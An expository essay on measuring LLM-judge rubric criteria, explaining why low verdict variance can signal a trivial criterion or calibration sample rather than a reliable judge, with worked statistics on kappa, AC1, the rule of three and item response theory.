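# When low variance in a judging criterion means triviality rather than reliability

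## Rubrics, judges and three kinds of variance

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to break an overall impression of quality into separate, stated requirements, and developers of large language models now use them in much the same way. Essays, health advice and contract summaries have no answer key for a program to check them against. Human experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, apply the rubric to each response. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that a judge with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

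Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a single overall grade, separate scores for a handful of dimensions, and "atomic" criteria, which are yes-or-no propositions. With an atomic criterion, the judge decides only whether a response meets a requirement, not how well.

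Developers often decide whether a criterion belongs in a rubric by looking at how much its verdicts vary, but low variance can count for or against it.

### From verdicts to a score

The judge receives the user's request, the response and one or more criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, makes a separate call for each criterion so that the verdict on one doesn't influence the verdict on another. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, reduces the number of calls by sending all the criteria at once.

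A formula then turns the verdicts into one number. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the absolute weights of the merits a response shows and the faults it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric for a recipe assistant has three criteria: "gives the oven temperature" (weight 5), "lists the ingredients first" (weight 2) and "advises serving chicken pink" (weight −3). A reply that gives the temperature, doesn't list the ingredients first and avoids the bad advice scores (5 + 3) / 10, or 0.8. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract faults instead of rewarding their absence, and divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, so the same reply scores 5/7, or about 0.71. Under either formula, the third criterion cannot change which of two replies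 scores higher if no reply recommends pink chicken.

The same number can serve as a reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early example, sorts criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, with critical facts and safety checks under Essential. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the rewards provide no training signal.

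A bad criterion can therefore distort a ranking or misdirect a training run, so developers try to catch it beforehand. They test the rubric's criteria and the judge on a set of responses called a calibration sample. The best samples come with gold verdicts, which experts supply or which follow from how the response was constructed. Rao and Callison-Burch used chemistry answers that human graders had already marked. Their judge matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% when its instructions included five worked examples. They balanced the examples between passes and fails, because a judge that sees mostly passes may infer that "pass" is the usual answer.

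Gold verdicts are expensive. Variance costs only more calls to the judge, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Three variances in one table

Suppose two judges apply the criterion "explains how to tell when the dish is done" to four replies, and each judge grades every reply twice.

| Reply | Judge A, run 1 | Judge A, run 2 | Judge B, run 1 | Judge B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
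| 2 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

*Between-response spread* is the difference in results between replies, which are the rows of the table. Reply 1 passes four times out of four, reply 2 three times, reply 3 twice and reply 4 never. *Repeat noise* is the change in a verdict when the same judge grades the same reply again. It appears once in the table, where Judge A changes its verdict on reply 2. *Judge disagreement* is the difference between judges on one reply. Reply 3 shows it without repeat noise, since the two judges disagree but each gives the same verdict every time.

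Let q be the probability that a given judge passes a given reply on a single run. Between-response spread is the variance of q across replies. Repeat noise is q(1 − q) averaged over the replies. For each reply, q(1 − q) is largest when the judge is equally likely to pass or fail it, and zero when the judge always passes or always fails it. Judge disagreement is the variance of q across judges on the same reply.

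If we had only the run 2 columns, we would see the judges conflict on replies 2 and 3, but we couldn't tell that one conflict was noise between runs and the other a consistent disagreement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states the general rule that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor", and uses three runs for that reason.

Generalizability theory, a framework from educational measurement, separates these quantities by splitting the variance of a set of scores by source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a simulated case in which three models, each with four wordings of the same instructions, score 120 short texts five times. Real differences between texts account for 67.5% of the variance, the models' disagreement about which texts are better for 9.5%, and run-to-run variation for 6.7%. The usual check, repeating one model with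 one prompt, shows high agreement here (.91 to .94, where 1 is perfect), but it can detect only run-to-run variation. When Kishore also counts a change of model or wording as a source of error, the reliability of a single score drops to .74.

In the simulation, Kishore also gave the artificial judges a bias toward long answers. This increased the between-response spread by moving the scores of long and short answers further apart, but none of the agreement figures revealed the bias. So a large spread isn't necessarily good either, because responses can score differently on a criterion for reasons unrelated to it.

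Real judges' consistency with themselves can differ widely from their agreement with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models from different companies apply 931 criteria to the output of three systems on a benchmark of AI research questions. The models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, treats a judge's stability over repeated runs and its agreement with other judges as separate questions.

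### Two readings of a low figure

Some developers want a criterion's scores to have low variance. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system with more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health assistants, and reports each criterion's run-to-run variance under the heading "lower is better". An earlier framework, AgentEval, keeps criteria whose scores stay stable over repeated grading. Other developers want high variance. *EvoRubric* (2026) describes a training method that counts a criterion as discriminative only if its scores differ within the current group of responses, and that leaves older criteria with zero variance out of the score.

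These rules are mostly compatible. Zhang and colleagues want scores to vary little when a judgment is repeated, while *EvoRubric* needs scores to vary between responses. A sensible developer would want both. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this combination by choosing the criteria that carry the most information about differences between systems, from those that competent graders can apply consistently. It treats consistent application as necessary but not sufficient for an expert's endorsement, and assigns zero information to any criterion whose verdict never changes.

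*FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, applied the two demands in sequence. It began with 14,450 candidate criteria and kept the 3,687 on which three judges agreed for all ten reports under a query. It then discarded 1,087 of these, more than a quarter, because they gave all ten reports the same verdict. Of the discarded criteria, 1,056 had received "yes" every time.

In *Prosa*, some of the agreement among judges came from criteria that all 16 models passed. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed these criteria, along with criteria whose verdict changed over three runs and some other defective kinds, and unanimous verdicts fell from 87.6% to 83.8%. They attribute the drop to removing the criteria that every model passed, which are the easiest to agree on.

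### Four combinations

Repeat noise and between-response spread can each be low or high. The recipe assistant example includes a criterion for each of the four combinations, judged on a sample of ordinary replies.

| | Low between-response spread | High between-response spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Low repeat noise** | "Never advises serving chicken pink": every reply passes on every run | "Gives the oven temperature": half the replies do, half don't, and the verdicts never change |
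| **High repeat noise** | "Has a warm tone": the replies are all equally lukewarm, and the verdict on each one flips from run to run | "Suits a beginner": clear replies pass and muddled ones fail, but many in between flip |

The oven-temperature criterion is the ideal case. The beginner criterion gives real but noisy information, and a developer can reduce the noise by averaging several runs or tightening the wording. The warm-tone criterion is close to worthless on these replies, but a single run would not reveal this, because about half the replies would pass and half would fail, as with the oven-temperature criterion. The problem only becomes visible in a second run, when different replies pass and fail.

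A developer who calls the chicken criterion excellent based only on its low repeat noise is going beyond the evidence, and so is one who throws it out based only on its low spread.

### What no noise and no spread can mean

In *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment*, Arabzadeh, Kiseleva and colleagues (2024) graded three AI agents on simulated household chores. Scores for "task understanding" were nearly the same for all three agents, whether or not they had completed the chore. The researchers listed three possible explanations: all the agents understood the task, the criterion was redundant for comparing these agents, or the judge could not score it meaningfully. They were right not to choose one, because the scores could not show which was correct.

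Lin (2026) later measured the same problem in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, in which six model configurations answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and each graded every answer three times. For six of the questions, mostly free-form writing, the source published no rubric. On these, the average marks of the different answers had a standard deviation of only 0.043 of full marks, against 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. The variation between repeated gradings was also the lowest of any group of questions, at 0.019, because, as Lin puts it, "a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable". The judges disagreed with each other about as much as on most of the other questions, so the stability of each judge did not reflect a shared view of the answers.

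The essays may have received similar scores because they were equally good, or because the judges could not tell good prose from bad. Lin says that only human graders could decide. The judges gave a blank answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings, but that is a very coarse test of literary judgement. The examining boards publish no model essays that could have anchored the top of the scale. A more detailed rubric did not spread the scores out, even on a question with 26 defined levels.

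Suppose two judges grade 200 recipe replies, none of which advises serving chicken pink. One judge checks every cooking instruction, while the other is broken and returns "pass" whatever the text. Both pass all 200 replies, and do so again on a second run. Repeat noise, between-response spread and judge disagreement are all zero, and even the broken judge's verdicts are all correct. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a real pilot with this flaw. The judge's scores on 20 responses did not change between two runs, and the reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, as it would have been for a judge of any quality.

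More judges would not necessarily help, because judges agree most readily on clear-cut material. In a test of emotional-support conversations, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that judges agreed at the top and bottom of the scale and disagreed most in the middle. Judges can therefore agree on a sample of plainly acceptable replies even if they would disagree about a doubtful one.

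Telling the careful judge from the broken one requires showing both a reply that recommends pink chicken. This reply is a *triggering case*, which is a response for which the criterion's rarer verdict is correct. A triggering case is usually a violation, but if almost every response fails a requirement, it is the rare response that meets it. The *trigger rate* is the share of triggering cases in a sample. A criterion is *trivial on a sample* when the correct verdict is the same for nearly every response in it and the judge returns that verdict. The chicken criterion is trivial on the 200 safe replies.

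If 20 of those replies are replaced with dangerous ones, the careful judge returns 180 passes and 20 fails, while the broken judge still returns 200 passes and is wrong about 20 of them. The criterion's wording, its importance to the cook and the abilities of the two judges have not changed, yet the criterion is no longer trivial. Triviality depends on the sample as well as the criterion, so calling a criterion trivial without specifying the sample is incomplete.

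A criterion can be both trivial and reliably applied. The careful judge applied the criterion reliably to the 200 safe replies, and it was trivial on them. The low variance was compatible with both facts but was evidence only of triviality.

Anthropic's guidance for developers recommends tests that mirror the real distribution of tasks and also include edge cases. The edge cases matter because a calibration sample that only mirrors real use can miss rare failures. If one reply in a thousand gives dangerous advice, a sample of 200 will most likely contain no such reply.

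## How the sample sets a criterion's variance

The chicken criterion stopped being trivial when 20 dangerous recipe replies replaced 20 safe ones, although its wording and both judges stayed the same. Simple algebra gives the size of this effect and shows which of a judge's faults a given sample can reveal.

### Splitting the variance of a verdict

If each pass on a yes-or-no criterion counts as 1 and each fail as 0, the mean verdict is the pass rate, p. The mean squared verdict is also p, since 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so here it is p − p², or p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when half the responses pass, and falls to 0.09 at a 90% pass rate and 0.0099 at 99%. The variance therefore gives no information beyond the pass rate, and a developer who ranks such criteria by variance is ranking them by how close their pass rates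 are to one half.

A criterion's total variance is the sum of the spread between responses and the noise from scoring the same response repeatedly, by the law of total variance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the same law to benchmark answers.

Three numbers are enough to work out both parts for the chicken criterion. The trigger rate t is a property of the sample. The other two are properties of the judge: its sensitivity s, which is the share of triggering cases it detects, and its false-flag rate f, which is the share of the remaining responses it wrongly fails. Assume for now that all triggering cases are equally hard, so that the judge flags each of them with probability s on any run, and each safe reply with probability f. A yes-or-no event with probability s has variance s(1 − s), so averaging over the sample gives:

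repeat noise = t·s(1 − s) + (1 − t)·f(1 − f)

For the spread, the probability of a flag takes only two values, s in a share t of the sample and f in the rest. Its mean is ts + (1 − t)f. Triggering cases lie (1 − t)(s − f) from that mean, and safe replies lie t(s − f) from it on the other side. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives t(1 − t)²(s − f)² + (1 − t)t²(s − f)², which simplifies to:

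between-response spread = t(1 − t)(s − f)²

In both formulas, every term containing sensitivity is multiplied by t, so a judge's ability to catch violations has almost no effect on either figure when the sample contains few of them.

### One judge on two samples

Suppose the judge has a 50% chance of catching any given dangerous reply on each run and wrongly flags one safe reply in 200, so s = 0.5 and f = 0.005. This is a poor safety check because it misses dangerous advice half the time. Two runs on a reply with flag probability q disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the share of replies on which two runs agree is one minus twice the repeat noise.

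| | 1% of replies dangerous | 50% of replies dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 99.0% | 74.8% |
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.1887 |
| Repeat noise | 0.0074 | 0.1275 |
| Between-response spread | 0.0024 | 0.0613 |
| Two runs agree on | 98.5% of replies | 74.5% of replies |

The judge treats any given reply the same way in both columns. The repeat noise is 17 times as high in the second column only because the mix of replies differs.

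Of the 0.0074 variance in the first column, 0.0049 comes from false flags on safe replies and 0.0025 from coin-toss verdicts on dangerous ones. A much better judge, with the same false-flag rate but a sensitivity of 95%, would give the same verdict in two runs on 98.9% of replies. That is only 0.4 percentage points higher than for the useless judge, or less than one reply in a sample of 200. On the balanced sample, the rate is 94.8% for the better judge and 74.5% for the useless one, a gap of about 20 points.

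Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, states that, in general, raw agreement stays the same at every trigger rate only if each rater's sensitivity equals its specificity (1 − f, the share of non-triggering cases it correctly leaves alone). The further apart the two are, the more raw agreement depends on the sample's trigger rate. The poor judge's sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity is 0.995.

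### Correcting for lucky agreement

Some agreement is luck. Two raters who each fail a random 1% of replies will agree about 98% of the time, whatever the replies contain. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement that the two raters would reach by handing out verdicts at random, each at its own pass rate. For the poor judge's two runs on the 1% sample, Pe is 98.0%. The observed 98.5% covers about a quarter of the distance from there to 100%, so kappa is 0.25. On the balanced sample Pe is 62.3% and kappa is 0.32.

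When the two raters are two runs of one judge, kappa equals the spread (the variance that comes from differences between replies) divided by the total variance. In this example, kappa is a better measure than raw agreement because the judge is poor and kappa is low on both samples.

Kappa can also be low for a good judge. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described pairs of raters with high agreement and low kappa, a pattern that researchers now call the kappa paradox. It appears when most cases fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that the expected agreement then approaches the observed agreement, so small fluctuations in either can change kappa greatly, even pushing it below zero. In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. The raters agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03.

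Gwet thinks such raters should count as highly reliable, and proposed a replacement for kappa called AC1, which keeps kappa's form but changes the expected agreement. Gwet reasons that lucky agreement can occur only when at least one rater is guessing, and that a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it by dividing the variance of the verdicts by the largest possible variance. For a pass rate p, this ratio is 4p(1 − p), and half of it, 2p(1 − p), is the new expected agreement. For the 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

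AC1 relies on the inference in question, because when nearly all the verdicts are the same, its formula estimates that the raters rarely guessed. Gwet also assumes that any verdict that is not a guess is correct. A broken judge that passes everything violates this assumption, yet its AC1 is 1 when its repeated verdicts agree.

The table applies all three measures to two runs of the same judge.

| Sensitivity | Trigger rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
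|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1% | 98.5% | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 50% | 74.5% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 1% | 98.9% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 50% | 94.8% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

At a trigger rate of 1%, AC1 is nearly the same for the two judges, while kappa is clearly different. But kappa alone is not enough to grade a judge either. The good judge's kappa is 0.15 when one reply in a thousand is dangerous, which is lower than the poor judge's kappa when one in a hundred is dangerous.

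Researchers who meet the paradox mostly prefer AC1 or raw agreement. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, with a reported kappa of 0.00 both times. The study treats AC1 as the correct figure. The second kappa should be reported as undefined, because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless every score is the same, in which case the formula becomes 0/0. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of instructors graded student peer reviews on 24 criteria, and on several of these more than 90% of reviews got the same score. Raw agreement, weighted for near misses, averaged 0.89, while Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, averaged 0.13. On one group of criteria, at least one grader's scores did not vary, and the researchers rightly left the correlation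 blank. They consider raw agreement the most informative of these measures when scores are this lopsided.

That choice is reasonable for estimating how often two graders will give the same mark, but it doesn't help show whether they would recognise the rare case. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, agreement was 0.842, kappa 0.042 and AC1 0.881. On the trial's design, kappa was 0.230 and AC1 0.781. The researchers attributed the lopsided design ratings to evaluators who lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the standard parallel one. The low kappa for design therefore pointed to a real problem, while the fairly high AC1 partly reflected a habit of choosing the usual answer. The researchers nonetheless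 recommend always using AC1.

Kappa can be exactly zero because one rater gave every case the same verdict. If one rater passes everything and the other passes 95%, they agree on 95% of cases, and the agreement expected by chance is also 95%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason, on subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant class. Kappa would be the same whether that annotator judged every case correctly or chose the dominant class without reading.

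Kappa and AC1 can even move in opposite directions on the same data. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models search 15,600 company filings for numerical limits in debt covenants, the conditions that lenders impose. Each model flagged 20% to 22% of filings based on the main report alone, and about three percentage points more when the attached loan documents were included. The share of filings on which two models disagreed changed by at most 0.3 points. Kappa rose for all six pairs of models and AC1 fell for all six, because the higher flag rate lowered kappa's expected chance agreement and raised AC1's. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes the general point that the "chance" term follows from an assumed model of how raters behave, so a researcher who switches from kappa to AC1 estimates a different quantity.

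It is sensible to report agreement and detection separately. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement between models that screen papers for literature reviews, and also counts the relevant papers each model wrongly excludes.

### A measure that depends on the coding

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is often used to compare spread between quantities on different scales. That makes it tempting for a rubric that mixes yes-or-no criteria with scores out of ten.

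For a pass/fail criterion with pass rate p and passes coded as 1, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is √((1 − p)/p). At a 99% pass rate, that is 0.10. Coding failures as 1 instead changes neither the verdicts nor the standard deviation, but it lowers the mean from 0.99 to 0.01, which raises the coefficient to 9.95.

Rubrics contain both codings. "Never advises serving chicken pink" is a merit that nearly every reply earns, while "advises serving chicken pink", with a negative weight, is a fault that hardly any reply shows. A rule that keeps criteria with a coefficient of variation below 0.5 would keep the first wording and discard the second. The same problem affects scored criteria. Marks with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 have a coefficient of 0.11, but if the developer reverses the scale so that 1 is best, the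 coefficient rises to 0.33. Plain variance and kappa avoid this problem because they don't change when the coding is reversed, though they still depend on the trigger rate.

### Samples with no triggering case

At t = 0, the spread is zero and the repeat noise is f(1 − f). Neither depends on sensitivity, so no statistic computed from the verdicts can estimate it, however many runs or replies a developer collects.

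A sample can easily contain no dangerous replies by accident. If 1% of replies are dangerous, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing none. If 0.1% are dangerous, the chance is 82%. Even at 1%, a typical sample contains only two dangerous replies, and the poor judge catches both on a single run a quarter of the time.

The same calculation in reverse shows which trigger rates a sample with no events can rule out. Suppose experts read 200 replies and find no dangerous advice. The largest trigger rate t that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − t)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 3/200, or 1.5%. For any sample of n with no events, the limit is roughly 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this shortcut, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A product that handles a million requests a day could give dangerous advice 15,000 times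 a day and still plausibly produce a sample of 200 replies that contains none.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the same rule for drug trials that report no side effects, but tells reviewers to ask first how thorough the detection methods were. That question also matters when the judge is a language model. Zero flags in 200 replies limits the flag rate to 1.5%, but the trigger rate could be higher if the judge misses violations. It could be 3% if the judge catches half of them, and any rate if the judge catches none.

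### Range restriction

The same issue arises with scores on a scale. A reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, or true variance / (true variance + noise variance). Suppose the replies' true quality has a variance of 4 and the judge's noise has a variance of 1. The reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the developer keeps only the better replies, and their true quality has a variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, even though the judge is as noisy as before. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a simulation has reproduced it for a language-model judge. A related result in item response theory is that a test item yields almost no information about a model that is sure to pass it.

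Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, constructed an example in which three judges rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. All the ratings fall between 3 and 5, and the judges' agreement is high but their reliability is low. Tinsley and Weiss say the counsellors may really have been alike, or the judges may have misused the scale. To find out which, they suggest having the same judges rate people known to differ in empathy.

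Tinsley and Weiss also discuss an index by Finn that avoids the low figure. It compares the judges' differences with those that random ratings across the whole scale would produce, and gives 0.93 for these data. But they warn that Finn's index is too high if the judges habitually avoid the ends of the scale. AC1 has much the same weakness, since both measures can be higher when judges leave some of the available verdicts unused.

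Range restriction can also mislead people about human judges. A study of mock peer review reported an inter-rater reliability of zero for top-quality grant proposals. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) later examined real reviews of the full range of submissions to the National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and found that estimates from only a narrow band of quality will often be zero. Such a zero is therefore weak evidence that reviewers cannot judge proposals. A uniform sample raises raw agreement but lowers reliability coefficients, so a developer could use the same verdicts to argue that a judge is excellent or worthless.

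### When low variance supports a claim of reliability

Low repeat noise on an ordinary sample is evidence that a second run over similar responses would seldom change a verdict. That may be enough for a developer who only wants stable scores on everyday traffic. Showing that the judge applies the criterion reliably, and so catches violations when they occur, requires more evidence.

Repeat noise must be low among the triggering cases alone, where it equals s(1 − s). It is zero if the judge catches every violation, but also if it misses every one, so gold verdicts are needed to tell the two apart. Spread between responses on a mixed sample is a useful sign that the judge is distinguishing something, but that could be reply length, as it was for Kishore's artificial judges.

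Gold verdicts are also necessary because some violations are usually harder to spot than others. Suppose half the dangerous replies are blatant and the judge always catches them, while the other half are subtle and it never does. Its average sensitivity is still 50%, but its verdicts on dangerous replies are no longer random. On a balanced sample, two runs now agree on 99.5% of replies and kappa is 0.99, although the judge misses the same half of the dangerous replies every time. Adding judges may not expose these misses. Two other language models read in full a sample of the filings that all four of Gun's models had marked as having no covenant limit. Based on those readings, an estimated 5% of such filings did state one. All 16 misses in the sample traced back to rules the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which kinds of clause they were prompted to find.

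The sample must also contain enough triggering cases. The rule of three applies to misses as well, so a judge that catches 30 out of 30 violations could still be missing up to 10% of them. If it catches 60 out of 60, that limit falls to 5%. At a trigger rate of 1%, a random sample would need about 6,000 responses to include 60 triggering cases.

Finally, the violations in the sample have to resemble those the judge will encounter in use. Catching 60 replies that recommend pink chicken doesn't show that a judge will catch one that merely gives a roasting time twenty minutes too short.

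## What item response theory separates

A criterion's pass rate depends on both the quality of the replies and the difficulty of the criterion, so a rate of 99% can mean that the replies are excellent or that the requirement is easy to meet. Examiners face the same ambiguity when nearly a whole class answers a question correctly. Item response theory, a branch of educational measurement, addresses it by placing the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on a common scale. Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s. Several research groups have recently applied it to rubrics, usually treating replies as the test takers and criteria as the questions.

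### A curve for each criterion

Birnbaum's two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a response satisfies a criterion:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and θ (theta) is the quality of the response, usually on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which half of responses pass. The discrimination a sets how sharply passing depends on quality around that point. If a is large, P climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a narrow band of quality. If a is 0, quality doesn't affect the verdict.

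Among responses of the same quality, the verdicts have variance P(1 − P). The model also gives the information I that one verdict carries about quality:

I = a²P(1 − P)

When quality θ rises slightly, the pass probability P rises at the rate aP(1 − P), where a is the criterion's discrimination. Squaring this rate and dividing by the verdict's variance, P(1 − P), gives the criterion's information, a²P(1 − P). Information adds up across criteria, and the standard error of an estimate of θ is one over the square root of the total.

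The table compares three cases from the recipe assistant: "never advises serving chicken pink" under the careful judge, "has a warm tone", and the chicken criterion under a judge that passes nearly everything.

| | Chicken, careful judge (a = 2, b = −3) | Warm tone (a = 0.2, b = 0) | Chicken, lax judge (a = 0.2, b = −30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability at quality 0 | 99.75% | 50% | 99.75% |
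| Variance at quality 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Information at quality 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Pass probability at quality −3 | 50% | 35% | 99.55% |
| Variance at quality −3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.0045 |
| Information at quality −3 | 1.0 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |

At quality 0, the warm-tone criterion has 100 times the variance of the carefully judged chicken criterion, but a verdict on either gives the same tiny amount of information about quality. Average replies easily pass the chicken criterion, while warmth has little to do with quality at any level. At quality −3, reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take four criteria like the chicken one or about 440 like the warm-tone one.

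### Two causes of flat verdicts

In the model's terms, the first and third columns describe the careful and broken judges. Their verdicts on replies of average quality vary equally little, but for different reasons. The careful judge's criterion has a difficulty far below the quality of the replies in the sample, while the broken judge's verdicts hardly respond to quality.

Replies of average quality cannot distinguish the two judges. The model uses a and b only through a(θ − b), which at quality 0 equals −ab, and −ab is 6 in both columns. A sample of such replies can therefore reveal the product of difficulty and discrimination, but not either value separately. If the sample has 200 replies, each judge has a 61% chance of passing them all. At quality −5, however, the careful judge passes 2% of replies and the lax one passes 99%.

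A criterion can have low discrimination (a) even when the judge is good. For example, every judge may give the same, correct verdict on "Lists the ingredients first" in every run, but if good and bad replies are equally likely to list the ingredients first, the criterion's discrimination is zero. The model also doesn't distinguish between a judge that changes its verdict on the same reply from run to run and a judge that consistently gives different verdicts to two replies of equal quality.

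### What "sample-free" means

Psychometricians have long described the theory's parameters as "sample-free", which suggests that the choice of calibration sample doesn't matter. Benjamin Wright illustrated this claim in the 1960s in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, using the answers of 976 new law students to 48 reading questions. He calibrated the test once on the 325 weakest students, who all scored 23 or lower, and again on the 303 strongest, who all scored 33 or higher. The two calibrations were almost indistinguishable.

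Wright then split the questions into the 24 easiest and the 24 hardest. Students answered nearly seven more questions correctly on the easy half, but the model's estimates of their ability from the two halves differed by about as much as expected from measurement error. The equivalent for a rubric would be reaching the same estimate of a reply's quality whether it was scored on lenient or strict criteria.

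The demonstration depended on both groups giving plenty of right and wrong answers, so that the data showed which questions were harder even within a group. It also depended on Rasch's simpler model, in which questions differ only in difficulty. Wright and Panchapakesan therefore advised test makers, in *A Procedure for Sample-Free Item Analysis*, to build their pools from questions with similar discrimination and minimal guessing. For a rubric, assuming similar discrimination means assuming that the verdicts on this criterion track quality as well as the verdicts on the others do, which is the question at issue.

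Even under these conditions, the parameters are sample-free only up to a choice of scale, as *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) explains. Adding the same number to every quality and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does stretching the scale while shrinking every discrimination to match. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the mean quality of the sampled responses to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of −3 then means three standard deviations below that sample's average. A developer who refits the model on better responses will get a lower difficulty for the same criterion, unless shared criteria or responses link the two scales.

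### When every verdict is the same

Suppose all 200 replies pass the chicken criterion. For any positive discrimination a, the model fits this result better as the difficulty b falls, and the fit becomes perfect in the limit. So no finite b is best, and every positive a fits equally well. Wright and Douglas state in *Best Procedures For Sample-Free Item Analysis* that a test question everybody or nobody answers correctly has no finite estimate. Their procedure drops such questions before fitting the model. It then drops any test taker whose score on the remaining questions is perfect or zero, and checks the questions again.

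Samples that are merely too good cause a milder form of the problem. For their simulations, Wright and Douglas chose groups who found the test too easy or too hard, because these give the worst estimates of difficulty. In the chicken example, 200 replies of quality 0 would give an estimate of the criterion's difficulty with a standard error of 0.71, even if the developer knew a and the quality of every reply. With 200 replies of quality −3, the standard error would be 0.07.

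Poor estimates of difficulty have little effect on the ranking of test takers. Wright and Douglas found that, in realistic tests, random errors in the difficulties could reach a whole unit before the estimates of ability moved by a tenth of a unit. Such errors are acceptable to a developer who wants only a leaderboard, but not to someone who wants to know whether a criterion would catch a violation, because that depends on the difficulty estimate itself.

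Modern software rarely has to drop a constant criterion, because it adds a prior, a distribution that says which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. A common prior for discrimination (a) puts 95% of the probability between about 0.4 and 2.7. Peak information is a²/4, so it varies 50-fold across that range. The software will still print a plausible-looking estimate of a for a criterion that every reply passed, but that estimate comes almost entirely from the prior.

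### Selecting criteria by information

Chen and colleagues, whose CalibratedRubric extends the filters of *FinResearchBench II*, use item information to decide which criteria to keep. They argue that if every criterion has the same discrimination, a, and differences in ability between systems are ignored, the estimated information is a²p(1 − p), where p is the share of systems that pass. This is above zero exactly when the variance is, so a filter that removes constant criteria is an information filter with its threshold set at zero. Such a filter cannot rank the criteria it keeps, and it treats a criterion that only the strongest system passes the same as one that only the weakest passes.

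They also prove that their method never keeps a criterion that the variance filter would remove. This holds because they assign zero information to constant criteria by convention, but the model itself gives the chicken criterion an information of 1.0 at quality −3. The convention makes sense for comparing the systems at hand, but not for predicting how useful the criterion would be on worse replies.

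Even among criteria that vary, one with more variance can provide much less information. For responses whose quality follows a standard normal distribution, the total variance is about 0.014 for the chicken criterion and 0.25 for warm tone. Average information is about 0.05 for the chicken criterion and 0.01 for warm tone. Warm tone therefore has about 18 times the variance of the chicken criterion but about a fifth of the information, so ranking by variance reverses the order given by ranking by information.

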